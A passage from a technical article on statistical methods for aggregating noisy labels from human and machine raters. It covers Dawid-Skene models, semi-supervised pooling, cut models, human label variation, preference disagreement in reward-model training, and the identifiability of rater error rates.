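Design-based correction would also give about ±5.9 points if it used the best weight for the software's output. With a single yes-or-no feature, random sampling already guarantees everything the generative model assumes. With many features, the model can gain more, but only by assuming something about how they vary within each class. *Accuracy of Latent-Variable Estimation in Bayesian Semi-Supervised Learning* (2013) proves that when those assumptions are correct, a generative model estimates the missing classes more accurately than a discriminative one. ("Semi-supervised" means learning from labelled and unlabelled records together.) *Exponential Family Hybrid Semi-Supervised Learning* (2010) says that discriminative models tend to do better once labelled data are plentiful, which is a reason for combining the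 two types.

*Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2012) adds unlabelled records to a model with several fallible raters. In the paper's experiments, the model did better than both multi-rater methods that ignored unlabelled records and semi-supervised methods that ignored differences between raters.

Like design-based correction, these methods all depend on how the labelled records were chosen. They need the unlabelled records to resemble the labelled ones, apart from differences that the features capture.

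### A sparse case: Finnish bird recordings

Most real datasets are partly labelled. In *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (Wang, Lauha and Dunson, 2024), 46 Finnish birdwatchers listened to ten-second recordings on a website and listed which of 117 possible species they heard. The average birdwatcher labelled about 129 of the 3,997 recordings, so each recording had one or two listeners and 97% of the possible labels were missing.

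With so few labels, the priors matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues expected a given species to be present in about 2% of recordings. They expected birdwatchers to report 90% of the species that were present and to report an absent species only 0.5% of the time. Under these priors, if the only listener reports a species, there is a 79% probability that it is present. If a second listener doesn't report it, the probability falls to 27%. A majority vote would treat the first case as certain and the second as a tie.

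Wang and colleagues built four versions of the model, which differ in what they pool. All four use the whole collection to estimate how common each species is and how reliable each birdwatcher is. Two of them also let a birdwatcher's skill vary by species, with partial pooling. If someone has labelled only three recordings that might contain a wood warbler, the model estimates their skill with wood warblers mostly from their skill with other birds. Two versions, including one of the two with varying skill, group recordings by the mix of species in them, so a report of one bird raises the probability of others that tend to sing in the same places.

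To test the models, an experienced ornithologist labelled the 115 recordings that the simplest model was most uncertain about. Majority voting had an AUC of 0.849. Three of the models scored between 0.903 and 0.905, but the most elaborate one, which pooled skills and also grouped the recordings, scored only 0.881. This model had been the best or close to it in simulations with varying skill and species that always occurred together. Wang and colleagues think the real labels were too sparse for such a flexible model and expect it to improve with more labels.

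The test is limited because it covers only difficult recordings and treats one ornithologist as the reference standard. None of the four models uses the sound itself, so a recording that nobody has heard contributes nothing to them, for the same reason that an unread X-ray contributes nothing to Raykar and colleagues' model. Adding acoustic features would be the natural way to use these unheard recordings, which are much more numerous.

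### Classifiers and language models as raters

A program that assigns labels can join the model as another rater. It needs its own confusion matrix because programs, like people, have particular weaknesses. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compared three language models' labels with the most common human label on sentences that were factual, mixed or a statement of the writer's opinion. Overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%. The models matched people fairly well on factual sentences, but they differed substantially on the other two types.

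Some datasets have only machine raters. In *Label Curation Using Agentic AI*, Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues (2026) had three to seven AI models label each of four collections of images or videos, and combined the labels with Dawid and Skene's method. This was 1.4 to 5.8 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The method assumes that raters err independently, which is doubtful for language models that share training data and designs.

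A classifier's score can also enter as a feature. Meta uses a model of this kind, called Theodon, to estimate how much content on its platforms breaks the rules. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, explain that violations often make up less than 0.1% of content, so a random sample would contain hardly any. Meta instead uses a classifier to pick out likely violations and sends a sample weighted towards them to human reviewers. An earlier Meta model treated the classifier's score as one more rater. In Theodon, the score $s$ determines three other quantities:

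- the prevalence $\theta(s)$, which is the probability that an item with this score breaks the rules
- each reviewer's sensitivity $\psi(s)$ at this score
- each reviewer's specificity $\phi(s)$ at this score.

The model learns each rater's sensitivity and specificity as smooth functions of the classifier's score, so it does not assume that a rater is equally accurate on all items of the same class. The busiest rater in a public dataset of film reviews recognised positive reviews more often when the classifier scored them higher (sensitivity rose), but was also wrong more often about negative reviews with higher scores (specificity fell).

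Nguyen and colleagues compared several methods on those film reviews, using three human labels for each. They scored them by average precision across all thresholds, on which 1 is perfect:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three labels | 0.893 |
| Classifier alone | 0.921 |
| Dawid-Skene, without the classifier | 0.928 |
| Classifier sets the prevalence, as in Raykar and colleagues' model | 0.958 |
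| Classifier also affects reviewers' accuracy (Theodon) | 0.965 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the classifier set the prevalence. Varying the reviewers' accuracy as well added less.

### Whose answer the model estimates

When human and machine raters disagree systematically, adding a machine rater can change what the latent class means. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset of machine-written summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. They converted the ratings into choices between pairs of summaries and asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to choose as well.

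Language models often favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each pair in both orders. If $\theta$ is its real preference for summary A on the log-odds scale and $\beta$ is its bias towards the first position, then its log-odds of choosing A are $2\theta + 2\beta$ when A comes first and $2\theta - 2\beta$ when A comes second. Adding the two log-odds isolates $\theta$ and subtracting them isolates $\beta$, which would be impossible with only one order.

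The researchers then withheld each person's labels in turn and predicted them from everyone else's:

| Raters in the model | Experts' labels predicted correctly | Crowdworkers' labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| People and GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Without the language model, the five crowdworkers outnumbered the experts and largely determined the consensus. GPT-4o-mini tended to agree with the experts, and adding it moved the consensus to their side. Which group was right about the summaries, and whether both were judging the same quality, cannot be determined from the labels, so the analyst has to decide whose judgment the latent class should represent. An analyst who trusts the experts would consider the shift an improvement.

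One way to make that decision is to define the target explicitly. Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, predict the majority vote of a fixed panel and make no claim about a hidden truth beyond it. Their method models how the experts' votes correlate with each other and with a classifier, queries the expert whose vote would be most informative, and stops when the predicted majority is certain enough. On chest X-rays with a panel of five radiologists, it predicted every majority correctly while consulting an average of 2.55 radiologists per image, compared with 3.16 for the best alternative. A majority of five requires three matching votes, so the method often stopped before the outcome was guaranteed. Because its target is the majority vote, it reproduces any mistake that most of the panel would have made.

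A small set of human labels can also anchor machine raters to the intended categories. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had two language models classify how programmers described their use of AI, and used 400 human labels to set the starting values for EM. The result therefore depends on the quality of those labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that checking a machine against a person measures agreement with that person, which is the problem Hui and Walter had with imperfect standard tests. A machine that never made a mistake would appear to have a sensitivity of only 47% if it were measured against the imaginary rater with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, at a prevalence of 10%. The analyst can correct for this if the person's error rates are known and the person and machine err independently.

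### When unlabelled records outweigh the experts

Unlabelled records can also change the meaning of the latent class, which is the most serious objection to pooling them with expert labels. The experts may have labelled a hundred records, while tens of thousands have only features. The likelihood is a product over all these records, so a model that fits the features well can have a higher likelihood even if it fits the expert labels poorly.

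Suppose a hospital took half its X-rays on an old machine and half on a new one, and the images differ in brightness. Two experts who always agree have read 100 X-rays and called half of them positive. Another 10,000 are unread. An analyst fits a model with two classes, intending them to mean thickened and normal.

Over 100 X-rays, the labels favour the intended meaning by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Each pair of matching labels has a probability of 1/2 if the classes match the diagnoses, but only 1/4 if they match the machines, because the experts then appear to be tossing coins that happen to agree.

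Suppose that dividing the X-rays by machine makes the features of each one 1% more probable than dividing them by diagnosis. Over the unread X-rays, this favours the division by machine by a factor of $1.01^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{43}$. The model will therefore divide the X-rays by machine, and its "positive" class will mean something like "taken on the new machine". A warning sign would be that the model's estimates of sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1 for two experienced radiologists, as if they were guessing.

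Researchers have often found that unlabelled data harms classifiers. *On Measuring and Quantifying Performance* (2017) reports that classifiers trained with EM on labelled and unlabelled data often get much worse as unlabelled records are added. By contrast, ordinary supervised classifiers usually improve with more labelled data even if their assumptions are somewhat wrong. Liu, Zachariah and colleagues (2018) add in *Reliable Semi-Supervised Learning when Labels are Missing at Random* that restrictive assumptions about the features make a classifier's estimated error rate too low. Users may therefore not realise that anything is wrong.

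This is a reason to be careful with unlabelled records, but it doesn't rule them out. One remedy is to build the intended meaning into the model. In *A Hierarchical Graphical Model for Record Linkage*, Ravikumar and Cohen (2012) looked for duplicate database entries, such as two listings for the same restaurant, without any labelled examples. Their model had a latent variable for whether two entries matched overall and another for each field, such as the name or the address. Without constraints, the model could not fit the data at all. Once they required that two entries match only if all their fields match, it became competitive with methods trained on labelled pairs. In the X-ray example, a strong prior that the radiologists are competent would have a similar effect, because it would make the division by machine very improbable.

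### Down-weighting and cutting feedback

Another remedy is to give the unlabelled records less influence. If $\psi$ stands for the parameters that both kinds of record share, the analyst can replace the usual log-likelihood with

$$\log P(\text{labelled records} \mid \psi) + \eta \, \log P(\text{unlabelled records} \mid \psi),$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. At 1, this is standard Bayesian inference. With $\eta = 0.5$ in the X-ray example, the unread X-rays would favour the machines by a factor of about $10^{21}$ instead of $10^{43}$. The experts' $10^{30}$ would then prevail.

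At $\eta = 0$, the result is a *cut model*. The analyst estimates the shared parameters from the labelled records alone, and then uses those estimates, with their uncertainty, to classify the unlabelled ones. If $L$ and $U$ are the labelled and unlabelled records and $z$ is the true classes of the unlabelled ones, then

$$p_{\text{cut}}(\psi, z \mid L, U) = p(\psi \mid L) \; p(z \mid \psi, U).$$

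In standard Bayesian inference, the first factor would be $p(\psi \mid L, U)$. Removing $U$ from it prevents the unlabelled records from distorting the parameters, however many there are.

Carmona, Haines and colleagues (2024) needed this kind of control in *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Spatial Frequency Fields and Sample Locations*, a study of English dialects from about 1350 to 1450. Scribes spelled words according to local habit, so a text's spellings suggest where its scribe came from. In the region they studied, 120 "anchor" texts had a known origin, mostly because they were legal or administrative documents that named a place. Another 247 "floating" texts had no known origin. The researchers wanted to map where people used each spelling and to locate the floating texts on those maps. Location corresponds to the true class, and the anchors are the labelled records.

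In an earlier analysis of the same texts, Haines estimated the maps and the locations together. The floating texts often clustered along the edges of the region. Small faults in the model put some texts in the wrong places, which distorted the maps, and the distorted maps then moved more texts. Estimating the maps from the anchors alone gave better results.

Carmona and colleagues improved the model by building hundreds of spelling maps out of about ten basic patterns, which prevented the worst failures. Some faults remained, so they also hid the locations of some anchors and chose the value of $\eta$ that best recovered those locations. They concluded that spelling can locate a text to within roughly thirty kilometres.

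Cutting gives up the extra precision that made the unlabelled records attractive. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) shows that a cut model is more accurate than the full one when the suspect part is badly wrong, but has little benefit when it is only slightly wrong. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) explains why a value between 0 and 1 can be best. When there are few labelled records, a limited contribution from the unlabelled ones can substantially reduce uncertainty while adding only a little bias.

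Someone working with expert labels can choose $\eta$ in the same way, by hiding some of the labelled records and testing how well the model predicts them. But an expert's label may be wrong, whereas the places of origin named in the dialect study's documents are fairly reliable. Choosing $\eta$ this way keeps the latent class close to what the experts meant by it, but can't detect a mistake that all the experts share.

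## The case that disagreement is not error

Every model described so far assumes that each item has one true class or level, even if nobody can observe it. That is reasonable for an X-ray, because a man's pleura either has thickened or hasn't. The assumption is less obviously reasonable when raters judge whether a comment is offensive, a review is positive or one sentence implies another. Some researchers argue that such items can have several correct labels, and that a model built to find only one will underestimate the reliability of reasonable raters who choose another.

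### Why an item may have more than one correct label

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. In one sentence, patients given gadolinium agents showed signs of the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some raters labelled the relation "cause" and others "side effect". Under the official definitions, a cause is sufficient to produce its effect, while a side effect is only a possible result. The sentence does not show which applies, and most experts could not tell either. Aroyo and Welty concluded that the correct label was a matter of opinion.

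Some researchers regard disagreement among raters as information about the item being labeled. In one study, the raters all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed the relation "treats". They split between "treats" and "prevents" on a sentence saying that, when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. The split is a sign that the DDT sentence does not clearly express any relation.

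Aroyo and Welty therefore reject some common ways of improving a reference standard. They argue that detailed guidelines raise agreement without raising quality, because the guidelines force raters into choices they may not believe. One project's guidelines required raters to treat geographic relations as permanent, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from Washington counted as evidence that she was located there. In Aroyo and Welty's studies, medical experts did not do significantly better than online workers, and the experts more often labelled relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not express.

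Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the idea its usual name, human label variation. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that two views cannot both hold. A slip of attention still counts as an error, and Plank accepts that a single truth makes sense for some questions, such as whether a picture contains a bird.

Others go further. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from seven leading conferences and concluded that the idea of "ground truth" rests on a fallacy. Aroyo and Welty call truth outside mathematics "entirely relative", which is hard to accept for a melanoma diagnosis. But the argument applies to some expert work. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health AI, attributes experts' disagreements to different clinical philosophies, which averaging their ratings cannot reconcile.

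### How a single-truth model treats a minority

Suppose ten raters judge a joke. Seven call it acceptable and three call it offensive. A Dawid-Skene model gives every rater 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and half of all jokes are offensive. Each vote then changes the odds by a factor of four, and "acceptable" has four more votes than "offensive", so

$$\text{odds that the joke is acceptable} = 4^{7-3} = 256 \text{ to } 1,$$

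or a probability of 99.6%. With a hundred raters split 70 to 30, the probability would be practically 100%.

This calculation is right if there is a hidden fact that three raters missed. If the joke simply offends 30% of people, the model assigns a higher probability to a single answer as the sample grows, even though opinion stays just as divided. The posterior probability measures uncertainty about one answer, not the share of people who hold each view.

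If the same three people often object to jokes that the majority accepts, the model will also lower their estimated specificity and give their objections less weight on every item.

### When a group's shared answer is the thing being measured

An ethnographer who asks villagers about diseases knows neither the answers their culture gives nor which villagers know them best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced *cultural consensus theory* for this problem. The theory keeps the mathematics of a single answer, but the latent variable is the answer that the group shares.

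Each person $j$ has a competence $D_j$, the probability of knowing the shared answer to a question. Someone who doesn't know it guesses among the $L$ options. It follows that

$$P(j \text{ is correct}) = D_j + \frac{1-D_j}{L}, \qquad P(j \text{ and } k \text{ match}) = D_jD_k + \frac{1-D_jD_k}{L}.$$

For true-or-false questions, this is a Dawid-Skene model in which each person's sensitivity equals their specificity. A person with a competence of 0.7 answers correctly 85% of the time. The second formula relates competence to how often two people agree, which the ethnographer can observe. If two people give the same answer to 34 of 40 true-or-false questions, the product of their competences is about 0.70. Combining such equations for all pairs gives an estimate of each person's competence.

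Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with scores based on the real answers, and the inferred answers were right for all but one question. The exception was the statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students marked as true, although the star was Kirk Douglas. The model's answer was wrong about the film but correct about what most of the students believed.

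The theory requires a single culture, which the researchers offer a way to test. If people agree only because they all know parts of the same set of answers, one underlying factor should explain most of the pattern of agreement. Among the students, the largest factor was more than five times as large as the next. A second large factor would suggest that the group contains two cultures, or that its members share no answers. Romney and colleagues also warn against applying the model to personal preferences. With the original theory, researchers can detect that a group is divided about what is offensive, but they can't describe the division. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a later version that allows several sets of shared answers.

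"Competence" here means closeness to the group. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, added ten language models to the human respondents of the World Values Survey in ten countries. On some topics, certain models had higher competence scores than the people did, which shows only that their answers were closer to the majority's. On religion and corruption, the models' consensus answers matched the human ones for at least 80% of the questions on average, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. Adding such models as raters could make a society look more united than it is.

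### Separating interpretation from error

Chew and colleagues build their four sources of disagreement into a framework that allows for both many truths and plain mistakes. If rater $j$ labels item $i$ on occasion $t$, the label depends on

$$y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_i + \delta_{ij},\; \beta_i,\; \rho_j,\; \sigma_{ijt}).$$

Their examples come from judging whether remarks are offensive:

- $\mu_i$ is the meaning that raters share, and $\delta_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s own lasting interpretation. One person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does.
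- $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the item, as in the hierarchical models. Without context, nobody can be sure how to take "Oh, that's just perfect."
- $\rho_j$ is the rater's general tendency. Someone may consider sarcasm offensive but regularly fail to notice it.
- $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary noise.

The sum $\mu_i + \delta_{ij}$ is the truth as rater $j$ sees it. If every $\delta_{ij}$ is zero, each item has one truth and all disagreement is error.

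To test the framework, Chew and colleagues used the language data described in the first section, in which four raters decided whether one sentence followed from another and later reviewed all the labels. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had collected these labels for 500 items. Chew and colleagues defined an error in two ways, with very different results:

| What counts as an error | Variation between items (SD) | Variation between raters (SD) | Odds of error on ambiguous items, relative to others |
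|---|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 | 9.05 times |
| The rater later rejects their own label | 0.05 | 1.19 | 0.68 times |

Errors are concentrated on certain items when labels are judged against the consensus, but almost all the variation is between raters when the standard is each rater's own later opinion. A typical rater later rejected about 7% of their own labels. A rater one standard deviation above that would reject 21%, and a rater one standard deviation below would reject 2%.

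Chew and colleagues see this as evidence that the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. But how often people reject their own labels is different from how they interpret sentences. A careless rater who reviews their work honestly will reject many labels, and so will a careful rater who is very self-critical. In the framework's terms, carelessness and self-criticism are general tendencies ($\rho_j$), not interpretations ($\delta_{ij}$).

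The ambiguity figures also need care, because the researchers derived ambiguity from the raters' judgments. An item counts as ambiguous if the raters accepted more than one label for it in their reviews. On all other items, a label can differ from the consensus only if no reviewer accepted it, so such errors are bound to be rarer there. The definition also helps explain the 0.68, because a rater who stands by an unusual label can make the item ambiguous by approving that label.

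### One truth or many?

Chew and colleagues also devised a more direct test, based on whether each rater accepted each label. They split the variation in acceptance into four parts. If there is one truth per item, most of the variation should come from differences between items, because some items confuse everyone. If there are many truths, more of it should come from differences between the raters who gave the labels and between particular pairs of people, because people who read sentences alike will accept each other's labels.

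| Source of variation in acceptance | SD | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged the label | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Which item it was | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| The pairing of rater and judge | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Who gave the label | 0.13 | 0.02 |

They conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single one, relying mostly on the pairings. By their own criteria, the result is more mixed. In their ideal pattern for many truths, the pairings and the raters who gave the labels account for far more variance than the items. In their data, the items account for about four times as much variance as those two sources combined. The judges are the largest source of variance, but a judge who accepts more labels than a colleague may just be more lenient.

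The pairings are the best evidence for different interpretations, but in four of the 16, a person judged their own labels. Part of the variation may therefore reflect people's readiness to approve their own reasoning. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two raters could also agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

Four raters are also too few to measure how much people differ. Even if we knew each rater's leniency exactly, the 95% interval for the standard deviation, estimated at 1.08, would run from about 0.6 to 4.0. The data therefore can't establish that raters matter more than items. The raters were three master's students and a researcher, and the items came from a collection limited to sentences on which earlier raters had disagreed. The test shows how to look for many truths, but a convincing answer would need dozens of raters, a random sample of items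 and repeated labels.

### What to model instead

The simplest alternative to a single class is a *soft label*, which gives a probability for each class. Aroyo and Welty count how many people choose each relation. For one sentence, eight people chose "side effect", three chose "cause", and three other options got one vote each. They found that the overall distribution of votes stabilized at 15 to 20 raters per sentence, which is expensive. An estimated share of 60% has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five raters, and still 11 points with 20.

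A classifier trained on soft labels needs a matching test. Plank complains that researchers often train on the full range of labels and then score the result against a single correct one. An alternative is cross-entropy, which compares the classifier's probabilities $q_k$ with the raters' shares $p_k$:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k.$$

Suppose that 70% of raters find a joke acceptable. One classifier gives "acceptable" a probability of 95%, and another gives it 70%. Both match the majority vote, but their cross-entropies against the raters' labels are 0.93 and 0.61. Lower is better, so the second classifier scores better because it reflects the division of opinion.

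Soft labels do not record who disagrees, so they can't show whether the same three people object to every joke or a different three each time. A classifier can preserve this information by predicting each rater's label separately, but it then needs many labels from each rater. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead uses raters' backgrounds in a Bayesian model to distinguish lasting differences between groups from careless labelling. On synthetic data, the model recovered the correct labels better than traditional aggregation did, but this doesn't show how well background information explains real disagreements.

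All these methods depend on who the raters are. Imagine that 30% of men and 80% of women find a comment offensive. If 80 of 100 raters are men, 40% of the raters will call it offensive. Reweighting to a population that is half women raises the figure to 55%, which changes the majority label to "offensive". In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) therefore want researchers to recruit raters as they would for a survey, by defining a target population and setting quotas. They think different views are worth preserving for their own sake, even when this doesn't improve a classifier.

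Sometimes an institution has to make one decision despite disagreement. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions beside it. A dataset can likewise give one label to use and keep the others.

### Preferences used to train language models

Companies that develop language models face this problem on a large scale. They show raters two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a *reward model* to predict the choices, and adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual reward model gives each response a single score $r$ and assumes that

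$$P(\text{a rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with about 22,000 such comparisons and several raters for each. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then looked for the causes in small samples of these cases, often finding more than one:

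| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these are matters of taste or of how to read the request. Even the last row is only partly rater error, since one rater may overlook a mistake in a response while another notices it and considers it minor.

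A single score cannot represent such divisions among raters. If everyone is indifferent between responses A and B and chooses at random, half will choose A. If half the raters strongly want a short answer and the other half a long one, half will again choose A. The formula gives $r_A = r_B$ in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues replace each score with a normal distribution. In their model, a difference in reward of less than 0.5 means a tie, and one above 1.5 means a strong preference. If the difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% will, and 45% will have a strong preference one way or the other.

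Standard reward models did slightly worse than guessing at identifying the comparisons that divided raters most sharply, with AUCs between 0.40 and 0.49. The new models reached 0.58 to 0.65, but they still miss many divisive cases. The version with normal distributions was as good as the standard models at predicting which response people preferred.

Language models that judge other models' responses have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (74% of comparisons) as when they agreed (73%). When requests were unclear, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked what the user meant. Developers who rely on these scores would penalise models for asking, which is a reasonable way to handle an unclear request.

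Collecting more varied opinions does not solve the problem if developers later merge them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that a training method can start with diverse raters and still produce one target response. It cites another 2026 study in which the choice of raters and the treatment of disagreements changed the trained model's behavior. Xu and colleagues report that major public preference datasets have either one rater per comparison or one combined label, so other researchers cannot study the disagreement. HelpSteer2 originally published only average scores but now includes individual ones.

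Two recent papers question whether every label expresses a real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes choose a response without having a preference, and that other choices reflect weak preferences formed during the task. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change raters' state and therefore their labels. Some apparent differences between people would then disappear if the same people answered again.

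### The reply that some disagreement is plain error

Keeping every label also keeps the mistaken ones. In one of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' items, according to the first sentence, little effort was made to convert people in Asia despite the Jesuits' presence there. According to the second, the Jesuits' presence had helped to convert them. All four raters said that the second sentence contradicted the first, but one also said that the second followed from the first. On review, all four rejected that extra label, including the rater who had given it. A soft label made from the original five answers would have given the mistaken label a probability of 20%.

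When raters reviewed their own work, they stood by 89% of their label-and-reason pairs. The 500 items had received an average of 1.76 different labels each, or 878 in total, but for 129 of these, nobody who had chosen the label still defended it. Removing the pairs that raters rejected on review lowered the average to 1.50 labels per item and raised a chance-corrected measure of agreement from 0.35 to 0.50. When the researchers instead kept only the pairs that most of the other raters accepted, the average fell to 1.28 and agreement rose to 0.69. Much of the apparent variation was therefore error, but some items still had more than one label that people were willing to defend.

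Many researchers who want to preserve variation accept that some disagreement is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting disagreements that come from inattention or unclear instructions and recording those that come from personal beliefs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes only logical contradictions, such as a preferred response rated lower in quality than the rejected one, and models the remaining differences as a distribution.

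Most mistakes are harder to recognise than a contradiction. Another item in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data stated that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and asked whether it followed that one could cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction and later rejected that label, but two of the other three raters found the label reasonable. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count it as an error because the rater who gave it withdrew it, but someone who judges labels by whether they are defensible could just as well keep it. The raters also read one another's reasons before reviewing their own, so some may have changed their minds because others persuaded them. This kind of review also takes a lot of time. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the original labels and another 15 checking them.

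## Can raters' errors be learned without known answers?

When an item does have a single true class, the Dawid-Skene model and related models estimate how often each rater gets that class wrong, even though nobody has observed it. This works only if the model is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind would determine its parameters uniquely. If two different sets of error rates predict exactly the same labels, labeling more X-rays won't show which set is right. For yes-or-no labels, three raters are enough, provided that their errors are independent given the true class. However, the labels can rarely show whether this condition holds.

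### Counting the unknowns

A model can't be identifiable if it has more unknowns than the data have independent proportions. When $R$ raters label every item, there are $2^R$ possible patterns of labels. Their shares add up to one, so the data supply $2^R - 1$ independent proportions. The unknowns are two error rates for each rater and one prevalence, or $2R + 1$. Walter and Irwig compare the two:

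| Raters | Observed proportions | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

Three raters are also the minimum for scales with more categories. With four categories, two raters provide 15 proportions to estimate 27 unknowns, while three raters provide 63 proportions to estimate 39 unknowns.

To see what goes wrong with two raters, suppose that both say yes to 34% of items, both say no to another 34%, and each is alone in saying yes to 16%. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

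| Prevalence | Rater 1 (sensitivity / specificity) | Rater 2 (sensitivity / specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| 50% | 100% / 100% | 68% / 68% |
| 50% | 68% / 68% | 100% / 100% |
| 74% | 68% / 100% | 68% / 100% |

An analyst who uses rater 1 as the reference standard is choosing the second row, although the labels support it no better than the other rows.

Which items each rater sees also matters. In many clinics, only patients with a positive result go on to the next test. Walter and Irwig point out that each new test in such a sequence adds two unknowns but only one new proportion, so the unknowns increasingly outnumber the proportions. A labelling project has the same problem if a second rater checks only the first rater's positives and a third checks only the second's.

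### What agreement between two raters reveals

The equations are easier to solve with one new quantity. For each rater, let

$$J = Se + Sp - 1.$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one whose labels have nothing to do with the items. If $p$ is the prevalence, the share of items that rater $j$ labels positive is

$$q_j = (1 - Sp_j) + p\,J_j.$$

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, rater $j$'s average label is $q_j + (1-p)J_j$ on truly positive items and $q_j - pJ_j$ on truly negative items.

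The *covariance* of raters 1 and 2, $c_{12}$, is the share of items to which both say yes, minus the share we would expect if their labels were unrelated, $q_1q_2$. If the raters err independently within each class, they agree more than chance only because both respond to the true class. We can then multiply their departures from average within each class and add up:

$$c_{12} = p\,(1-p)J_1\,(1-p)J_2 + (1-p)\,pJ_1\,pJ_2 = p(1-p)\,J_1J_2.$$

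In the two-rater example, the covariance is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, $J_1J_2$ must be at least 0.36. The labels therefore rule out both raters having a $J$ below 0.6, but they give no further information about how the product is split between $J_1$ and $J_2$.

### Adding a second population

The covariance formula shows why two tests were enough for Hui and Walter, who gave them to two populations. In their tuberculosis data, the share of positive Mantoux tests rose from 3.2% in the school district to 69.4% in the sanatorium, and the share of positive Tine tests rose from 4.1% to 69.9%. If a test has the same error rates in both places, its increase equals its $J$ multiplied by the difference in prevalence. The increases were 66.2 and 65.7 percentage points, so the two tests must have almost the same $J$.

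The covariances supply the rest. They are 0.024 in the school district and 0.186 in the sanatorium. Dividing each by the product of the two increases cancels the $J$s:

$$\frac{c_{12}\text{ in population } g}{\text{product of the increases}} = \frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{(p_B - p_A)^2}.$$

This gives one equation for each population and leaves only the two prevalences, $p_A$ and $p_B$, unknown. Solving gives $p_A$ = 2.7% and $p_B$ = 71.7%, a difference of 69 points, so the Mantoux test's $J$ is 0.662/0.690, or 0.96.

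If the prevalences were equal, both increases would be zero and the method would fail. It also fails if the error rates differ between the populations. For example, a skin test that detects advanced tuberculosis more easily than a recent infection would have higher sensitivity in the sanatorium, and anyone using the formula would mistake this for a difference in prevalence.

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair applied this method to 411 American trials from the 1950s in which both the judge and the jury had given a verdict, using burglary and car theft as the two populations. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. They also estimated that judges would convict 0% of innocent defendants, but with a standard error of 40 points. An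 identifiable model gives the right answer with unlimited data, but 411 trials were far too few to estimate how often judges would convict the innocent.

Spencer also doubts that the error rates were constant, because cases differ in difficulty and in the strength of the evidence. A judge and a jury who hear the same convincing but mistaken witness may well make the same error.

### Solving the equations for three raters

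With a third rater, one population is enough. There are now three covariances, and dividing the product of two by the other isolates one rater:

$$\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = p(1-p)\,J_1^2.$$

To find the prevalence, we need the *three-way moment*, $t$. This is the average, over all items, of the product of the three raters' departures from their usual rates:

$$t = \text{average of } (y_1 - q_1)(y_2 - q_2)(y_3 - q_3) = p(1-p)(1-2p)\,J_1J_2J_3.$$

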